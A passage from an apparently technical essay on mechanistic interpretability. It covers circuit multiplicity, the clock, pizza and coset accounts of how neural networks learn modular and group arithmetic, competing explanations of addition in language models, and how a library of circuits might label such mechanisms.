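Rai and colleagues also showed that the usual test of a circuit can miss this problem. They searched for a single circuit using a mixture of addition problems and questions about boxes. The circuit they found recovered 92% of the performance on addition and 70% on the box questions, although the circuits found for each task alone did badly on the other task. The combined circuit consisted almost entirely of connections from those two circuits. A circuit can therefore pass the test while combining two mechanisms, and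 its contents depend partly on the examples the researcher chose.

### Can one network have several correct explanations?

Most searches return one circuit, but others might explain the same behaviour equally well. To check this, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on Boolean functions and tried to explain them as arrangements of logic gates. They kept the networks small enough to test every possible explanation. One computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

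Méloux and colleagues tried the two strategies researchers normally use on a network that computes XOR. The first is to find a part of the network that produces the right outputs by itself, then work out which gates its neurons correspond to. They found many parts that computed XOR perfectly, and several valid sets of gates for each. The second is to propose an arrangement of gates, then look for neurons that behave like it, even after someone changes the neurons' values. Two different arrangements fitted the network perfectly, each in several places.

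This can happen because a neuron's value isn't limited to 0 and 1, so someone has to decide which values count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron outputs a + b, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four possible inputs. The neuron computes OR if every value above 0.5 counts as 1, and AND if only values above 1.5 do. The rest of the explanation has to be consistent with this choice, but many explanations still met that requirement in Méloux and colleagues' networks.

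When a gate in a netlist has different correct labels on different cuts, the labels describe the same mechanism at different scales. Méloux and colleagues' explanations, by contrast, are incompatible with each other because they involve different intermediate steps or place the same steps in different neurons.

This makes retrained copies harder to compare. If a network has ten valid circuits for a task, the same search could return one of them from that network and a different one from an identical copy. Finding different circuits in two copies therefore doesn't show that the copies work differently. Researchers would first need to know how much the search results vary within one network. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studies this variation by changing seven choices in the analysis of a circuit, and concludes that the resulting evidence doesn't hold up under reasonable changes of method.

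The problem may be less severe in large models when their confidence in an answer is high. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined pretrained language models from three families as they answered ordinary questions. For each group of neurons that seemed to explain an answer, it tested every smaller subset. Often more than one subset was enough to produce the answer. Such alternatives were common when the model's confidence was low and less common when it was high.

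## Do networks that learn to add build the same adder?

Small networks that learn to add tend to use the same general method, though the details vary. They place numbers on circles and add them with trigonometry. This has little in common with how a chip adds, so a search for carries would find nothing. Researchers disagree about whether the variants are one algorithm or several, and they have at least three explanations of how large language models do ordinary addition.

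### Adding numbers as angles

Most of the evidence comes from modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network reads two numbers and an equals sign, and produces a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. It first memorised the training pairs, and began to answer almost all the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed generalisation is known as grokking.

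The weights showed how it did this. For a frequency k, write w for 2πk/p. The network then adds a and b in four steps:

1. The embedding matrix turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two points, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. This gives the point for a + b.
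3. For each candidate answer c, the output matrices compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.
4. The network adds up the results for several frequencies.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, each step round the circle is 360/7 degrees, or about 51.4, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. In coordinates, 5 is (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give (−0.22, 0.97), which is the point at 102.9 degrees, two steps from the start, so the answer is 2.

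One frequency doesn't separate the right answer from its neighbours very well. Adding more frequencies helps, because each one puts different numbers next to each other:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
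| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

There are 56 different frequencies modulo 113, and the network used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in its logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with this formula, the loss on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

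### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change to the network can produce a different method. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed so that every token gets the same weight. With ordinary attention, they found the method Nanda and colleagues had described, and they called it the clock.

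The clock has to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb), and attention can do this because the weights depend on the input and multiply the vectors that a head copies. Fixed attention can only add the two vectors. Those networks instead used what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza:

1. Place a and b on a circle, as before.
2. Take the midpoint between them. It lies on a line through the centre of the circle, at half the sum of the two angles.
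3. Use the MLP to double the angle, which gives the point for a + b. The MLP can do this roughly with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line, and these lines cut the disc into slices. Some midpoints are close to the centre, though, where the slices are narrow and hard to tell apart. This shows up in the logits. For a single frequency, they are

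clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza depends on how far apart a and b are. Modulo 7 with k = 1, four pairs that all add up to 2 give the correct answer these logits:

| Pair | Difference | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 and 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.22 |

A pizza network needs several circles to make up for this weakness, since numbers on opposite sides of one circle are usually closer together on another. When the researchers kept only one of a pizza network's circles, it got 32.8% of the answers right. With three circles it got 91.4%, while a clock network with three got them all right.

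The main test for telling the two apart, distance irrelevance, uses the logit of the correct answer for every pair of numbers a and b. Zhong and colleagues calculate how much this logit varies among pairs with the same difference, average the result over all differences, and divide by how much the logit varies across all pairs. The ratio is near 0 if the difference between a and b determines the logit, and near 1 if the difference doesn't affect it. Their example pizza scored 0.17 and their example clock 0.85.

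An ideal clock has no score, because its correct logit never varies and the ratio is 0/0. The test works on trained clocks only because their logits vary a little for other reasons. It also needs a cutoff, as the tests for induction heads do. Zhong and colleagues say that pizzas typically score below 0.4 and clocks above it, but they use a cutoff of 0.6 to classify their training runs.

A second test compares how the logits respond to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. A pizza network uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the responses should be identical. Their similarity was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network.

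"The Clock and the Pizza" mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions to test what determines the method a network learns. Networks with mostly fixed attention learned the pizza method, and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock method. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock. The change from pizza to clock was gradual, which suggests that some networks use a clock on one circle and a pizza on another.

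A library containing only the clock and the pizza would have left most of the networks Zhong and colleagues studied without a label. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged their numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless cites their paper, among others, for the claim that a circular arrangement is a robust regularity in modular addition. Some of this discrepancy may come from the strict definition, which required a network to score at least 99.5% on a measure of circularity.

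### From numbers to permutations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the clock to other group operations in *A Toy Model of Universality*. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the numbers modulo 113 with addition. Another example is the 120 ways of rearranging five cards, where combining two means doing one after the other.

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. The proposed algorithm looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c. If c is correct, the result is the identity matrix, whose diagonal entries have the largest possible sum. The network uses that sum as the logit for c. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2cos(w(a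 + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds each, and found signs of this algorithm in all of them. The representations the networks learned varied. Rearrangements of five cards have six representations, apart from a trivial one. Over 50 seeds, networks most often learned two, typically the sign representation, which records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices. Some seeds learned others as well or instead, and none learned the one with 6 × 6 matrices. Simplicity did not reliably predict which representations a network would learn, since some networks used larger matrices when smaller ones would have been enough. They interpret these results as weak universality.

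In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same networks for rearrangements of five and six cards and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that run simple tests instead of multiplying matrices. For example, a neuron might check whether two rearrangements in a row move a card from place 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement moves the card to some intermediate place, and the second fills place 5 with the card from some intermediate place. The card ends up in place 5 only if these two intermediate places are the same.

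The neuron gives each of the five places a number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) and subtracts the number for one middle place from the number for the other. The result is 0 only if the card ends up in place 5. Neurons can't output negative values, so another neuron subtracts in the opposite order. There are 25 combinations of starting and finishing places, and testing for all of them is enough to identify any rearrangement. A set of rearrangements that a neuron responds to in the same way, such as all those that move a given card to a given place, is called a coset.

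The two accounts share much of their mathematics. A 5 × 5 table of 0s and 1s can show which card goes where in a rearrangement. Removing the part that is common to all rearrangements from these tables leaves the standard representation. A neuron that only tracks where one card goes will therefore look like part of the standard representation in Chughtai and colleagues' analysis. The accounts differ over what happens between input and output, and much of the evidence fits both.

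Stander and colleagues say it took extensive effort to work out why the interpretations diverged. They conclude that even in this simple setting, it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation. For anyone building a library, this is a more serious problem than variation between seeds, because two careful teams studied the same kind of network on the same task and would have written different entries for it.

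### One template for all the variants

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock, the pizza and the coset tests are all versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

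Networks do something similar with waves. If a network adds modulo 66, the response of a neuron with frequency 11 repeats every six numbers. The neuron responds equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on, which form a coset. Modulo 67, the same frequency has a period that isn't a whole number, so the neuron responds to a similar set of numbers but with varying strength. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and together they leave one number that fits them all well.

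This explains why a few frequencies are enough. The researchers prove that m randomly chosen frequencies will, with probability at least ρ, put the correct logit ahead of every other by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for n = 113, and twelve are enough for a modulus of a million.

To compare neurons with different frequencies, McCracken and colleagues reorder the numbers so that every neuron has a frequency of 1. Modulo 7, for instance, listing the numbers as 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2 turns a wave with frequency 3 into a wave with frequency 1. Like a canonical form in Boolean matching, the reordering removes an arbitrary choice before the comparison. After reordering, neurons from clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs looked alike. In MLPs with up to four layers, the researchers could replace the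 neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy. The later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula.

McCracken and colleagues' template is very general. To fit it, a network only has to use a modest number of frequencies, with neurons that pick out different approximate cosets for each. They compare the template to a textbook search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. A network that fits the template adds with waves, but the fit doesn't show how the network combines them. The number of frequencies can also vary far more than the template suggests. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every possible frequency, while adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer cuts the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why. Their extension of the idea to all groups is a conjecture.

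A follow-up by much the same team, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes a stronger claim. It takes a clock and a pizza that Zhong and colleagues had released and examines the inputs to the MLP neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, including the supposed clock, these inputs formed the flat disc of a pizza, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variation.

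They explain this with a simple model of a neuron, in which its input is a wave in a plus a wave in b:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If φ and ψ are equal for every neuron, the neurons' inputs depend only on cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb), which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, and they form a disc. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the inputs keep a and b separate and form a torus, or ring doughnut. Across hundreds of trained networks, clocks and pizzas nearly always had matching phases. Only MLPs that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus. The disc is a flattened torus, so the researchers treat the two shapes as one family.

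On this account, the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. However, the argument depends heavily on how well its neuron model fits. A clock needs products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), and the model, a sum of two separate waves, contains none. Nanda and colleagues had described most neurons in their network with formulas that do include products.

The two teams also took their measurements at different points in the network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mainly compare the inputs to the first layer of neurons, while distance irrelevance is computed from the logits. Two networks could start from the same disc and still differ in how much their logits depend on the distance between a and b.

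*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied the logit test to networks that add modulo 31, trained with several learning rules. All of them scored between 0.976 and 0.990, well into the range for clocks. The paper also shows that a weaker test, fitting the clock's formula alone, would have been misleading. That formula explained 81% of the variation in artificial data from a pure pizza, almost exactly the share the two formulas predict (8/π²), so a good fit to one formula doesn't rule out the other.

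### Ordinary addition in language models

Language models mostly face ordinary addition, where the answer doesn't wrap around. Three accounts have received the most attention.

Nikankin and colleagues' *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond to simple patterns in a problem and promote the answers that fit. One neuron in layer 30, for example, most strongly promotes the tokens "5", "005" and "05". The paper classifies it under two heuristics, one for a digit pattern in the result and one for results from 4 to 6. The neurons produce the right answer together, because it fits more of the heuristics than any other answer.

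Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a line along which numbers increase with circles like those in modular addition. The model adds two numbers by combining their positions on the helix to find the position of their sum.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, uses to add two numbers. In their account, one path estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. A review of the paper describes one feature that works like an entry in a lookup table. It is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5.

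The accounts would explain 46 + 29 = 75 in different terms:

| Account | How the model might reach 75 |
|---|---|
| Heuristics | Some neurons promote answers that end in 5 and others promote answers in the seventies, and 75 gets support from both |
| Helix | The positions of 46 and 29 combine into the position of 75 |
| Parallel paths | One path estimates about 73, another finds that the last digit is 5, and the nearest such number is 75 |

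None of these accounts involves a carry from the units to the tens. In the last one, the estimate replaces the carry. It only has to be within 5 of the true sum, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart.

These explanations may be compatible. A circle with a period of 10 encodes a number's last digit, and the straight part of a helix encodes its rough size, so the two paths in Claude could be using different parts of something like a helix. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a pattern with a period of 10, so it could be a heuristic under one explanation and part of a circle under another. To confirm that the explanations are compatible, researchers would have to run all three analyses on the same model and show that they pick out the same neurons.

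Research from 2026 gives some support for a shared mechanism. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Feucht and colleagues found Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons in layer 18 for plain sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. These neurons divide into several parallel computations. Each is ambiguous, but together they determine one answer, much like the frequencies in a small network.

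*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports, according to its full title, that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. To find the month six months after August, a model of this kind would first compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February, instead of adding modulo 12 directly. Someone who assumed that every cyclic task uses modular addition would therefore choose the wrong library component to search for.

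How similar the mechanisms are across models is less clear. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that all the language models it examined represent numbers partly as waves, but only some do so in a way that lets a simple linear rule separate the numbers. Data, architecture, training algorithm and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) affect whether a model does this. A search for waves alone would therefore find them in all of these models, including those that can't easily use them.

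The paper also reports on models trained from scratch on addition. If the tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits, the model has to compute each group of the answer modulo 1,000, and circles appear. If each number is a single token, several methods work, and which one a model learns depends unpredictably on the training algorithm. Splitting numbers also brings back a kind of carry. In 123,456 + 200,700, the last groups add up to 1,156, so the model writes 156 and has to add 1 to the group before it.

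### What a library search would return

A search for full adders in a network that adds modulo 113 would fail, because the network has no binary wires or carries. An analyst could easily confirm that the whole network adds correctly by trying all 12,769 input pairs, but labelling its parts is difficult.

A better entry would be a formula with blanks, like the one for counters. It would specify that waves in a and b combine into waves in a + b, and leave the frequencies blank. A separate entry for each set of frequencies wouldn't be practical, because there are 3,819,816 ways to choose five frequencies out of 56. For other groups, the blanks would be the representations or the cosets, depending on which account is right.

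Whether the clock and the pizza need separate entries depends on how much detail the library records:

| Level of description | Two hardware adders (ripple-carry and carry look-ahead) | Clock and pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Same | Same, once fully trained |
| General method | Same: work out the carries, then the sum bits | Same: combine several waves |
| How the parts compute it | Different: carries pass along a chain, or logic computes several at once | Different according to Zhong and colleagues, nearly the same according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |

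In hardware, both levels are useful. An analyst who wants to know which part of a chip does addition needs one label for both adders. But an equivalence check like ReVEAL's can be far slower if the reference circuit has the wrong type of adder, so a library for that purpose has to label the two separately.

The comparison with hardware is limited because two correct hardware adders give the same output for every input and differ only in properties such as speed and size, whereas a clock and a pizza choose the same answer but give it different logits. If damage or further training left a pizza with fewer circles, its errors would be concentrated on pairs of numbers that are far apart on the remaining circles, while a clock's would not. An analyst who cares about such failures needs to know which one the network uses. The library could hold a single entry for adding with waves, and the search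 could record the frequencies and the distance irrelevance score with each match, as a Boolean matcher can record which inputs it had to invert.
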